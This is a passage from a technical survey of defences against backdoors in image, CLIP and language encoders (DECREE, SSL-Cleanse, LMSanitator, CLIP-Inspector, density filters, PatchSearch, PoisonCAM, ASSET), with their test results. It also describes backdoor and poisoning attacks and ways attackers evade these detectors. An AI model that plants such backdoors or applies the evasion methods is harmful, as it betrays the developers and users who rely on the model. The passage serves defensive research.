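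DECREE then divides the mask's size by the largest norm an input can have, which is the norm of an all-white image, and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. This score is a third of the share of the image that the trigger covers, because Feng and colleagues define the mask with one value per pixel and a colour image has three. They nevertheless treat the score as the full share. For a white 10×10 patch on 32×32 images, DECREE found a mask that summed to 114 out of a possible 1,024, or 11% of the image, and the score was 114/3,072 = 0.037. The threshold of 0.1 therefore corresponds to about 30% of the image.

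The defender also needs some clean images to stamp. Feng and colleagues used 1,000, but the score for the same kind of encoder hardly changed with 50, at 0.034. The images can come from a shadow dataset, which wasn't used to train the encoder. This should work because the trigger is supposed to move any image to the target embedding. When they used STL10 images to scan encoders trained on CIFAR-10, the scores still separated clean encoders from backdoored ones. One search on a CIFAR-10 encoder took 15–20 seconds.

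### The test on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones. Of the backdoored encoders, 297 were attacked with BadEncoder and had a picture as the target. The other 36 were CLIP encoders attacked with Carlini and Terzis's method and had a set of captions as the target. DECREE flagged all 297 picture-target encoders and 33 of the 36 caption-target ones. It wrongly flagged two clean encoders, and its AUROC was 0.998.

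The three missed encoders all had captions about the digit "one" as their target. Feng and colleagues suggest that triggered embeddings are less concentrated when several captions ("a photo of a …", "a blurry photo of a …") are targets together. A slightly higher threshold would have detected these encoders too.

The test favoured the detector in some respects. For picture targets, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders whose ASR was at least 99%, and the trigger in the main test was always a white square in the lower right corner. In smaller experiments, the square's position made little difference, but a green or purple square scored about 0.08, much closer to the threshold than the white square's 0.037. A white 14×14 square, which covers 19% of the image, scored 0.049.

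### Triggers that cover the whole image

DECREE assumes that the trigger is compact. A 24×24 patch, the size that Feng and colleagues used on larger images, covers 576 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image, or about 1.1%. A frequency trigger such as CTRL's changes every pixel. A detector that flags any trigger smaller than 10% of the image would therefore catch the patch and miss the frequency trigger. The outcome is the same on DECREE's own scale, where the patch would score 0.004 and a full mask would score 0.33.

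A faint mask over the whole image could also have a small sum, since its values need not be 0 or 1. When Feng and colleagues ran DECREE on CTRL, it did not find such a mask. The score was about 0.23, so DECREE missed the backdoor.

Feng and colleagues doubted that image-wide triggers posed much threat to encoders. They used two in BadEncoder's training procedure, WaNet's slight warp and a pattern that differs from image to image, and both had an ASR of about 10%, no better than chance. CTRL, however, succeeds without a compact trigger.

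DECREE also gave a score of about 0.23 to an encoder backdoored with SSLBKD, although that attack uses a patch. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the attack being weak, with an ASR below 10% in their test. They did detect CorruptEncoder, which also poisons training data with a patch but had a high ASR, at a score of about 0.08.

### Clusters in place of labels

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) designed *SSL-Cleanse* to detect CTRL and SSLBKD. It follows the logic of Neural Cleanse but uses clusters of embeddings instead of classes.

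The defender first embeds a sample of unlabelled images and groups them with K-means, which requires the number of clusters in advance. To choose that number, SSL-Cleanse tries several values and computes a silhouette score for each. For one image, let $a$ be the average distance to the other images in its cluster and $b$ the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The image's silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is close to 1 when the image is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. The score for each value is the average silhouette over all images.

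An existing method chooses the number of clusters at the point where the curve of these scores bends most, but on ImageNet-100 it chose 20. Zheng and colleagues smoothed the curve by averaging neighbouring scores and got 100, the true number of classes. Detection accuracy was then 80%, which they describe as a 30% improvement, so detection depends heavily on a good estimate of the number of clusters.

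Next, SSL-Cleanse inverts two triggers for every cluster. It takes an image $x_i$ from the cluster and an image from elsewhere, stamps the candidate trigger on the second to get $x'_j$, and minimises

$$-\cos\big(E(x_i),E(x'_j)\big) + \lambda R$$

For the first trigger, the penalty $R$ is the size of the mask, which favours small patches. For the second, $R$ is the size of the product of the mask and the pattern, which favours faint triggers even if they cover the whole image. The weight $\lambda$ changes during the search.

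The last step compares trigger sizes across clusters. For a trigger of size $v$, the anomaly index is the distance of $v$ from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. Suppose five clusters have triggers of size 50, 52, 48, 51 and 12. The median size is 50, the distances from it are 0, 2, 2, 1 and 38, and the median distance is 2. The last cluster's index is 38/2.97 = 12.8, which is above the threshold of 2, so SSL-Cleanse would flag the encoder and identify that cluster as the target.

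This comparison needs no fixed limit on trigger size, but one of the clusters has to correspond to the target. If the attacker chose a target unlike anything in the defender's images, there might be no such cluster. DECREE avoids this problem because it does not need to know where the images collapse.

Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 600 clean and 600 backdoored encoders, trained with BYOL, SimCLR and MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. Its overall accuracy was 81.3%. The reported figures imply that it caught 243 of the 300 encoders backdoored with CTRL and 207 of the 300 backdoored with SSLBKD. The overall accuracy is well below DECREE's on BadEncoder, but CTRL and SSLBKD are harder to detect, and Zheng and colleagues put DECREE's accuracy on them at about 50%, no better than guessing. SSL-Cleanse also needs more images than DECREE, about 10% as many as the training set contains.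 With half that number, its accuracy on BYOL encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with CTRL fell from 80% to 71%.

After finding a trigger, SSL-Cleanse can train the encoder to ignore it. It keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored encoder as a guide and makes two altered views of each clean image. The frozen copy embeds the first view. The encoder under repair embeds the second, which carries an inverted trigger half of the time, and training pulls the two embeddings together. This teaches the encoder to give an image the same embedding with or without the trigger. The trigger always comes from a different cluster than the image, since a trigger moves images toward its own cluster and an image from that cluster is already there.

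The results for SimCLR were:

| Training data and attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SSLBKD | 42.2% | 0.6% | 84.9% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CTRL | 81.8% | 1.2% | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| ImageNet-100, SSLBKD | 31.9% | 0.6% | 60.2% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet-100, CTRL | 45.0% | 0.3% | 52.9% | 51.0% |

BYOL and MoCo v2 gave similar results, with an ASR below 2% in every case. When Zheng and colleagues used a repaired CIFAR-10 encoder for two other downstream tasks, STL10 and traffic signs, the ASR was also below 2% on both, though accuracy on STL10 fell by 2.5 percentage points. The repair requires an inverted trigger, so it cannot fix the quarter of backdoored encoders that the detector missed.

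### Loosening the collapse

An attacker who controls training can try to keep triggered embeddings apart. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding a term to BadEncoder's loss that penalises similarity among triggered images. A weight $\alpha$ sets how much the term counts. They trained ten encoders for each value and report the averages:

| $\alpha$ | Clean accuracy | ASR | DECREE's score |
|---|---|---|---|
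| 0 | 76.2% | 99.7% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 73.0% | 93.6% | 0.084 |
| 1 | 72.5% | 69.9% | 0.140 |
| 2 | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.276 |

At $\alpha = 1$ the average score is above the threshold, so the attack evades DECREE but loses about 30 percentage points of ASR. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to evade the detector while keeping a high ASR. But an ASR of 70% is still a serious problem for most systems, and the two parts of this attack's loss conflict, because one pulls all triggered embeddings towards the embedding of a single picture while the other pushes them apart. A downstream classifier assigns a whole region of the embedding space to the target class, so a better attack could spread the triggered embeddings over that region. DRUPE comes closer to doing this.

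Data poisoning may produce a looser collapse without any such effort. Li and colleagues found that CTRL's triggered embeddings are tightly packed, but this is a much weaker condition than an average similarity of 0.99. DECREE's constraint suits attacks that aim for a single point in embedding space.

### Language encoders

In some attacks on language encoders, the attacker picks a single vector in advance and trains the encoder to output it whenever a sentence contains the trigger, usually a rare word or a meaningless string such as "cf". The backdoor does not depend on a particular task, because any classifier trained later will assign that vector to some class. Attackers often use several vectors in one encoder to improve the odds that one of them is assigned to the class they want.

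Searching for the trigger is harder with text, because words are discrete and an optimiser cannot change one gradually into another. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) searches for the planted output vector instead. It inserts seven adjustable word embeddings at a random position in clean sentences, without requiring them to match real words. It then adjusts these embeddings to move the encoder's output far from what it was for the same sentence without the insertion, and to make the outputs for different sentences alike. A further term in the objective keeps the search away from vectors it has already found.

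The search often fails, so LMSanitator repeats it from different starting points. It then discards any inserted vector whose values lie outside the range of real word embeddings, or that moved the outputs without bringing them together. If any vector remains, it flags the encoder. The defender needs about 2,000 clean sentences.

Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator on 480 clean and 480 backdoored versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language encoders, and it classified 92.8% of them correctly. It missed 40 backdoored encoders, 27 of them versions of RoBERTa-large, which suggests that its search has more trouble converging on large models. Wei and colleagues had tuned its settings on encoders backdoored with BToP, one of the four attacks in the test. LMSanitator missed 1 of 120 encoders with BToP but 18 of 120 with another attack, NeuBA, so its accuracy against an unfamiliar attack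 could be lower than the average.

A longer search on 42 other backdoored encoders recovered 239 of the 252 planted vectors. LMSanitator also found 11 of the 12 vectors in two backdoored encoders that the NeuBA researchers had published online. It sometimes returned vectors that no attacker had planted, which Wei and colleagues traced to combinations of two triggers in the same sentence.

The recovered vectors can protect a system without any change to the encoder. This suits prompt-tuning, in which a developer freezes a large model and trains only a small set of extra parameters for each task. LMSanitator compares the signs of the encoder's output with those of each recovered vector. An unrelated output of 768 numbers should match about half the signs. If more than 80% match, LMSanitator flags the sentence as containing a trigger. It then deletes words, first one at a time and then in longer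 runs, until the match disappears, and passes what is left to the classifier.

Across 72 combinations of encoder, attack and task, the attack success rate fell below 5% in 50 cases and stayed above 15% in five, with a maximum of 37.1%. These are best-case figures, because Wei and colleagues gave the monitor any planted vectors the search had missed.

### When only the text side collapses

CLIP can also be prompt-tuned, and a backdoor in this setting can leave the image encoder untouched. In CoCoOp, the developer freezes both of CLIP's encoders and trains a small network. This network takes an image's embedding and produces additional word vectors, which CLIP's text encoder combines with each class name. Classification otherwise works as in zero-shot use.

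A company that does this training for a customer can plant a backdoor in the small network. In the BadCLIP attack, a faint pattern over the whole image barely moves the image embedding, and the embeddings of triggered and clean images largely overlap. But the small network amplifies the difference. Its outputs for triggered images collapse into a tight cluster and shift the text embeddings so that the attacker's class becomes the nearest. A search for collapse in the image embeddings would find nothing unusual, because the attack leaves the image encoder unchanged.

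Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, therefore look for the effect where image and text meet. Let $l_k(x)$ be the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the text embedding that the tuned model produces for class $k$. For each candidate class $c$, CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint change $\delta$ that maximises the average of

$$l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{k\neq c} l_k(x+\delta)$$

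over 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of the candidate classes. No pixel value may change by more than 4/255. The limit applies to how strong the trigger is and not to how much of the image it covers, so CLIP-Inspector does not assume a compact trigger.

After 32 steps per class, CLIP-Inspector tests the resulting pattern on other images. It scores each class by how often the pattern works and how low the loss was, then standardises the scores within the model. If the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the mean, it flags the model and reports that class.

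Jindal and colleagues trained one clean and four backdoored models on each of ten datasets, using four attacks. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. Its AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, a later inversion method. It missed two backdoored models and flagged one clean model, all on datasets of textures, satellite images or aircraft types, where the models had trouble distinguishing classes. The detector's list of 50 classes always included the true target, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors that target a class outside the list.

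Jindal and colleagues also tried an attack that trains the model to respond to the exact trigger but not to close copies of it. CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoor reliably, and the attack success rate fell from 98.5% to 64.4%. In a smaller test, CLIP-Inspector detected backdoors planted in CLIP's image encoder itself.

The inverted pattern can also repair the model, although unlike detection, this requires labelled images. Jindal and colleagues stamped the pattern on clean images and briefly trained the model on them with their correct labels. The average attack success rate fell from 84.4% to 6.1%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 81%.

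### Small collapsing patterns in clean models

All of these detectors assume that a clean model has no equally small pattern with the same effect. This is not guaranteed. Researchers have long known that a clean classifier can have universal adversarial perturbations, which are patterns that mislead it on most images although nobody planted them. Jindal and colleagues note that some inversion methods find such patterns and raise false alarms. The rates at which the four detectors flagged clean models give some idea of how often this happens:

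| Detector | Clean models tested | Wrongly flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | 111 | 2 | 1.8% |
| LMSanitator | 480 | 29 | 6.0% |
| CLIP-Inspector | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| SSL-Cleanse | 600 | 74 | 12.3% |

The detectors examined different kinds of model, so their rates are not directly comparable, and ten clean models are too few for a reliable estimate. CLIP-Inspector's threshold also looks low. If a clean model's 50 class scores followed a normal distribution, the highest would be more than two standard deviations above the mean in about two thirds of clean models. Jindal and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on a few known clean and backdoored models instead.

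The most direct evidence for the assumption is their comparison of classes within backdoored models. On four datasets, the pattern inverted for the attacker's class worked on 91.1% of images on average, while the patterns for the other classes worked on 4.6%. The 4.6% figure depends on the search limits, which allowed only very faint changes and 32 steps. SSL-Cleanse's higher false alarm rate may come partly from its clusters, since a cluster close to many others would need only a small trigger even in a clean encoder.

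If one published encoder in a hundred had a backdoor of the type tested, SSL-Cleanse would raise about 16 false alarms for every backdoor it caught, and DECREE about two. A false alarm may do little harm if the developer repairs the encoder, because SSL-Cleanse's repair lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points in most tests. A developer who instead rejected every flagged encoder would mostly reject clean ones.

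## Filtering training data by neighbourhoods and clusters

An organisation that trains its own encoder can try to remove the poisoned samples from its data. With most detectors, the defender trains an encoder on the suspect data, uses it to score the samples, discards the suspicious ones and trains a second encoder on the rest. The first encoder may well have a backdoor. This helps the defender because an encoder that has not learned the trigger will hardly react to it. The two encoders can have different architectures.

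A filter fails if it leaves enough poisoned samples for the backdoor to survive, or if it discards so much clean data that the second encoder performs worse. Some filters work well only if poisoned samples are rare, others only if the trigger is a compact patch, and others only if the defender has a small set of images known to be clean.

### Distances between neighbours

A simple score for a sample is the distance from its embedding to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, written $k$-dist. A large value means the neighbourhood is sparse. But some kinds of clean image have more spread-out embeddings than others, so a large $k$-dist does not always mean that a sample is anomalous.

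The local outlier factor allows for this by comparing a sample's neighbourhood with those of its neighbours. Its simplified version, SLOF, is

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

where $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$. A value near 1 means that the sample is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a larger value means that it is more isolated.

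In an invented example, the embeddings lie on a line and $k = 2$. Four clean samples form a dense group at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and four others form a sparse group at 30, 40, 50 and 60. One poisoned sample is at 8.

| Sample | $k$-dist | SLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Dense group, inner samples (1 and 2) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Dense group, outer samples (0 and 3) | 2 | 2 |
| Poisoned sample (8) | 6 | 4.5 |
| Sparse group, inner samples (40 and 50) | 10 | 0.75 |
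| Sparse group, outer samples (30 and 60) | 20 | 2 |

The poisoned sample's nearest neighbours are at 3 and 2, with $k$-dists of 2 and 1, so its SLOF is (6/2 + 6/1)/2 = 4.5. This is the highest in the table, although all four samples in the sparse group have a larger $k$-dist.

Now suppose there are two more poisoned samples, at 8.1 and 8.2. The three poisoned samples become each other's nearest neighbours, and none has a SLOF above 1.5. The clean samples at the edges of their groups now look more suspicious. Both scores can therefore miss poisoned samples that have at least $k$ close companions.

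### Why poisoned CLIP samples look isolated

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang and colleagues use these scores to find poisoned images in CLIP's training data. They use the 2.3 million images they could still download from CC3M, a collection of about 3 million captioned web images. To save time, they compare each image with a random batch of 2,048 image-caption pairs instead of the full dataset. They set $k$ to 16 and count both image and caption embeddings as possible neighbours.

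Poisoned images had sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones. Huang and colleagues explain that poisoned images share the trigger, so training groups them together in a region far from the clean data. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 poisoned samples on average, so a poisoned image is usually the only poisoned one in its batch, and its nearest neighbours are distant clean samples.

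This helps reconcile the result with the dense clusters that Li and colleagues found in image-only encoders. They clustered a full training set, in which hundreds of poisoned samples could be each other's neighbours. A tight group looks like a few isolated points in a small random sample of the data. A defender who searched for neighbours in all of CC3M, with 230 poisoned images close together, might get the opposite ranking.

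Sampling does not seem to be the whole explanation, though. Huang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for a patch trigger:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples expected in a batch | AUROC, $k$-dist | AUROC, SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 102 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.954 | 0.630 |

$k$-dist still separates poisoned from clean images perfectly at a 5% poisoning rate, when each batch contains about a hundred poisoned images, many more than the 16 neighbours that the score uses. In this model, poisoned images seem to be more spread out than clean ones, even among themselves.

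At a poisoning rate of 10%, the assumption that poisoned samples are rare no longer holds, and SLOF does little better than chance. Raising $k$ to 256, more than the expected number of poisoned samples in the batch, brings both scores back to about 1.00. A large $k$ seems safer because the defender does not know the poisoning rate, especially as detection at low rates hardly changed for $k$ between 16 and 256.

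Local intrinsic dimensionality, a related score, measures how quickly the number of samples grows with distance from a given point. Its AUROC was 0.993 at a poisoning rate of 0.01% but 0.003 at 1%. At the higher rate, the ranking reversed, and nearly every poisoned sample scored below nearly every clean one. A defender who used this score without knowing the poisoning rate could keep the poisoned samples and discard clean ones.

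A low poisoning rate is a reasonable assumption for web data. An attacker can buy expired domains that a dataset still links to and replace the images there. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale dataset this way costs about $10, while poisoning 0.1% costs about $10,000. The assumption is weaker for a small or specialised dataset, where a few hundred images can make up several per cent of the data.

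### Detection results

Huang and colleagues tested two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 vision transformer. In most of the attacks, the attacker gave the poisoned images new captions about bananas. In the clean-label attack, the attacker left the captions unchanged and added the patch only to images whose captions already mentioned the target. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.01% to 0.1%.

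| Attack | ResNet-50, ASR | ResNet-50, AUROC of SLOF | ViT-B/16, ASR | ViT-B/16, AUROC of SLOF | ViT-B/16, AUROC of $k$-dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.999 | 99.8% | 0.964 | 0.985 |
| Patch, clean-label | 95.0% | 0.971 | 19.0% | 0.715 | 0.692 |
| Faint cartoon image over the whole picture | 75.9% | 0.999 | 95.8% | 0.884 | 0.997 |
| Three triggers with several targets | 74.7% | 0.987 | 36.2% | 0.862 | 0.783 |

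With the ResNet-50, detection was nearly perfect except on the clean-label attack. That attack probably produces more entanglement because the poisoned images match their captions, which should lead the encoder to place them near clean images of the target. Detection of the clean-label attack was also weaker on two other web datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.89 to 0.90.

The vision transformer gave less reliable scores, so Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on what is left. In some of these tests the backdoor was also weak, which left less for a detector to find. The clean-label attack, for example, had an ASR of only 19%.

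A third density score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), adjusts SLOF's ratios for the local intrinsic dimensionality around each neighbour. It performed almost exactly like SLOF on the ResNet-50. Isolation forest, a general outlier detector that does not use neighbourhoods, did too, except that it was weaker on the clean-label attack. So most poisoned images stand out from the entire dataset as well as from their neighbours.

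Computing the density scores took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. ABL, the loss-based method, took 4.1 hours, and Cognitive Distillation, which searches for the part of each image that determines the encoder's output, took 11.2 hours. None of these times includes training the first encoder, which took about 100 GPU-hours. For a trainer who would not otherwise have built that encoder, training it adds far more compute than the scoring does.

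Huang and colleagues also tested an attack in which the attacker controls training and adds the poisoned samples' SLOF to the loss, so that the encoder learns to make them look less isolated. SLOF still detected them with an AUROC of 1.00. An image has different neighbours in every batch, so a position that looks normal in one batch can look isolated in another. They tested only one such attack, which used a patch trigger and was not designed to match the whole distribution of clean embeddings, as DRUPE is.

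### The cost in clean data

A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate has to decide how many samples to discard. If 1% of a dataset's 100,000 samples are poisoned and the defender discards the 10,000 with the highest scores, at most 1,000 of the discarded samples are poisoned, so the precision is at most 10%. In general, if a share $p$ of the data is poisoned and the defender discards a larger share $r$, the precision is at most $p/r$, however good the detector is. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, discarding 10% of the data gives a precision of at most 0.1%.

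Huang and colleagues used DAO to discard 10% of CC3M, then retrained the ResNet-50 version of CLIP from scratch. Clean accuracy is zero-shot classification accuracy on ImageNet, and it is low because 2.3 million pairs are very few for training CLIP.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
| Patch, clean-label | 95.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
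| Photo filter | 78.7% | 9.6% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| Faint cartoon image | 75.9% | 0.6% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Three triggers with several targets | 74.7% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% |

The clean-label result shows that a filter does not have to find every poisoned sample. The backdoor disappeared even though the 10% filter must have left at least 80 of the roughly 1,600 poisoned images, since catching 95% of them would have meant discarding about 11% of the clean data. For the ordinary patch attack, discarding 1% of the data was enough to remove the backdoor.

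Accuracy fell so little partly because some of the discarded data was useless. Many of CC3M's links now lead to a placeholder for an unavailable image, which the dataset still pairs with the original caption. With linear classifiers on seven other datasets, average accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less for most attacks, but by three points for an attack with several triggers. Under that attack, accuracy on food photographs fell from 54.4% to 47.1%.

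Low precision is therefore acceptable when data is plentiful and the aim is only to train a safe encoder. It is a problem when the dataset is small, and it could also do harm when rare images matter, because a density filter removes unusual samples by design. A training set of medical scans, for example, might lose most of its examples of a rare disease.

### An unintended backdoor in CC3M

When Huang and colleagues ranked the images in CC3M without adding any poisoned samples, they noticed a group of similar pictures near the top, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These pictures appear 798 times and make up about 0.03% of the dataset, a larger share than many deliberate attacks use.

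To check whether the pictures act as a trigger, they searched for a pattern that moves images towards the embedding of this caption. When they pasted the pattern on ImageNet test images, its attack success rate (ASR) was 92.4% on their own CLIP model. They ran a similar search on a model published by OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. That model was trained on CC12M, a larger web collection, and the pattern they found had an ASR of 98.9%.

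An optimised pattern can mislead a clean model too, so Huang and colleagues repeated the search with "a photo of great white shark" as the target. In two attempts, the patterns reached only 45.4% and 13.1%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the birthday cake search started from one of the actual pictures and the shark searches started from random noise. Still, it suggests that a repeated picture can create a backdoor without an attacker, and that a published model has one.

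### Patches that move images into another cluster

PatchSearch searches the images for the trigger itself. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues designed it to defend against the patch attack by Saha and colleagues (*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, 2023). It needs neither labels nor trusted images, and relies on the trigger being small but having a large effect on the embedding.

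PatchSearch trains an encoder on the suspect data, then groups the embeddings into 1,000 clusters with K-means. Poisoned images should land in the same clusters because they share the trigger. For a given image, PatchSearch uses Grad-CAM to highlight the parts that most influence the similarity between the image's embedding and the centre of its cluster, instead of the usual class score. PatchSearch then cuts out the most highlighted 60×60 window as a candidate trigger.

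Next, the defence pastes the candidate window on 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the cluster of the image the window came from. This count is the source image's poison score. The test images are close to the centres of their own clusters, which makes them hard to move. Many should move if the window contains the trigger, but few should if it contains something like a dog's ear.

Scoring every image this way would be slow, and most of the work would be wasted on clean images. PatchSearch therefore scores two random images from each cluster, drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats until no clusters are left. It scores 2,000 images in the first round, 1,500 in the second, 1,125 in the third and so on, for a total of about 8,000, or 6% of the ImageNet-100 training set.

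The search finds a few strong suspects, but ranking images by poison score does not always separate all the poisoned images from the clean ones, so PatchSearch trains a classifier to recognise the 20 highest-scoring windows. The positive examples are training images with one of the windows pasted on at a random place and size, and the negative examples are the original images. Because some originals are poisoned and therefore mislabelled, the defender leaves out the most suspicious ones and stops training early to limit the damage. The defender then runs the classifier on the full dataset and removes every image it flags.

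Tejankar and colleagues poisoned half or all of the images in the target class, which is 0.5% or 1% of the data, and averaged the results over ten targets:

| Encoder and poisoning rate | Poisoned samples found | Precision | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with BYOL, 0.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% | 42.0% | 0.7% |
| ViT-B with MoCo v3, 0.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| ViT-B with MoCo v3, 1% | 99.0% | 59.5% | 51.2% | 1.5% |

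Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. It is also practical to look through the flagged images, since there are only one or two thousand and about half of them carry the patch.

PatchSearch needs an encoder in which the backdoor works well. In a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2, the attack success rate was only 14.2%, and PatchSearch could not find the poisoned samples reliably. Tejankar and colleagues instead searched with ViT-B, which is more vulnerable to the backdoor, and trained the ResNet-18 on the cleaned data. The ResNet-18's attack success rate fell to 0.8%.

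The method also assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object in the image. CTRL violates this assumption because no window contains its whole trigger. Detection was best with windows close to the trigger's actual size of 50×50 pixels. A defender who doesn't know that size can try several window sizes and choose the one whose poison scores vary most relative to their mean. In the tests, this was also the most accurate size.

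PatchSearch always returns 20 suspects, even when nobody has poisoned the data. On a clean dataset it removed about 6,000 images, or 5%, and accuracy fell slightly. The number of images it removes is therefore not evidence of an attack.

### Masking the trigger

In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) replace the Grad-CAM step, which they found often highlights the wrong region. Their method, PoisonCAM, masks parts of the image and checks whether the image's cluster changes. If a mask hides the trigger, a poisoned image should move from the trigger's cluster to the one that fits its content.

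PoisonCAM makes 256 masked copies of each image, each with a random 60×60 window blacked out, and embeds them. Most masks miss the trigger, so PoisonCAM takes the most common cluster among the 256 embeddings as the image's usual one. A mask that moves the image out of this cluster gets a score of 1. Any other mask gets a score between 0 and 1 that increases with the embedding's distance from the cluster's centre. Each pixel then gets the average score of the masks that covered it. The window with the highest total becomes the candidate trigger, and the remaining steps are almost the same as in PatchSearch.

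Qian and colleagues compared the two methods on ImageNet-100 with 0.5% poisoning and a ViT-B trained with MoCo v3. Tejankar and colleagues had used the same dataset, rate and type of encoder, so their own figures for PatchSearch can stand beside the rerun:

| Method and source of the figures | Poisoned samples found | Precision | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch, Tejankar and colleagues | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 |
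| PatchSearch, rerun by Qian and colleagues | 84.4% | 5.4% | 12,808 |
| PoisonCAM, Qian and colleagues | 98.7% | 49.3% | 1,571 |

PoisonCAM finds triggers much more accurately than PatchSearch did in the rerun, but its accuracy is almost identical to PatchSearch's original result. The claim that masking finds triggers far more accurately therefore rests on the rerun. Qian and colleagues used the official PatchSearch code but had to train their own backdoored encoders, because the original ones were not public. PatchSearch may depend heavily on details of that training. In the same comparison, the average attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 4.8% with PatchSearch and to 0.7% with PoisonCAM.

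In the same study, the backdoor targeting "laptop" caused 2,390 false positives after 60 epochs and 2,593 after the full 200, so a defender could have saved time by stopping the first encoder's training early. With "goose" as the target, false positives rose from 566 after 60 epochs to 1,758 after 200, so early stopping is riskier when the backdoor develops slowly.

PoisonCAM still needs a compact trigger, since a 60×60 mask would leave most of an image-wide pattern in place.

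### Training a detector against a clean set

ASSET, the detector by Pan and colleagues, makes no assumption about the trigger's shape, but it does need its 1,000 trusted images, which can be unlabelled. It lowers the variance of a network's outputs on these images and raises it on suspicious training samples, so that poisoned samples stand out. For an image $x$ and outputs $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the variance is

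$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{var}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i(x) - \bar f(x)\right)^2$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the average output. Outputs of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 have a variance of 0.007, and outputs of 3, 0 and −3 have a variance of 6.

The simplest version of ASSET would raise the variance on all the suspect training data, but this works poorly in two cases. When poisoned samples are rare, they contribute little to this step, so it mostly raises the variance of clean samples. When a backdoor takes many epochs to learn, the detector memorises individual images in the meantime and gives a high variance to all the suspect data.

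Pan and colleagues therefore nest a second, smaller optimisation inside the first. They run each batch through an encoder trained on the poisoned data, then train a small network on the encoder's outputs to predict 0 for trusted images and 1 for suspect ones. The network cannot distinguish clean suspect images from trusted ones, so its predictions for them are uncertain, but its predictions for poisoned images can become confident. ASSET raises the variance only on samples with unusually confident predictions.

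To choose a threshold, ASSET discards the half of the training data with the highest variance, fits a normal distribution to the rest, and flags every sample that is extremely unlikely under that distribution. The defender does not have to guess the poisoning rate, as long as it is below 50%.

ASSET's results against CTRL on SimCLR carried over to three other self-supervised methods on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned:

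| Training method | Poisoned samples found | Clean samples wrongly flagged | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 98.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% | 3.7% |
| BYOL | 94.6% | 0.6% | 39.7% | 4.4% |
| Masked autoencoder | 97.2% | 0.7% | 15.9% | 3.4% |

ASSET also found 91–98% of the poisoned samples in two weak patch attacks (ASR of about 10% or less). On SimCLR, the five other detectors each found less than 10% of them. ASSET therefore has an advantage over methods such as PatchSearch, which need a strong backdoor.

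With MoCo v3, ASSET flagged about 490 poisoned images and 160 clean ones, a precision of about 75%. At 0.01% poisoning, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of 3%. Pan and colleagues did not test ASSET on CLIP.

The trusted images in these tests came from the CIFAR-10 test set, so they were certainly clean and closely matched the training data. A defender with web data may have neither advantage. A random sample of a thousand images from a dataset with 1% poisoning would include about ten poisoned ones, and inspecting them by eye would not reveal a trigger like CTRL's. ASSET would then learn to give the trigger a low variance too. If the trusted images came from a different source, clean images of subjects missing from that source could look poisoned.

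An attacker who knows the detector can also avoid it. Pan and colleagues tested this against ASSET on supervised classifiers by adding noise to each poisoned image to lower its variance in a copy of the detector. For the patch attack BadNets, this cut the share of poisoned samples found from 99.5% to 60.6%, and the ASR after filtering was 58.3%. When the attacker guessed the detector's architecture incorrectly, ASSET found 99.7% of the same poisoned samples.

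## Reconstructing the image from its embedding

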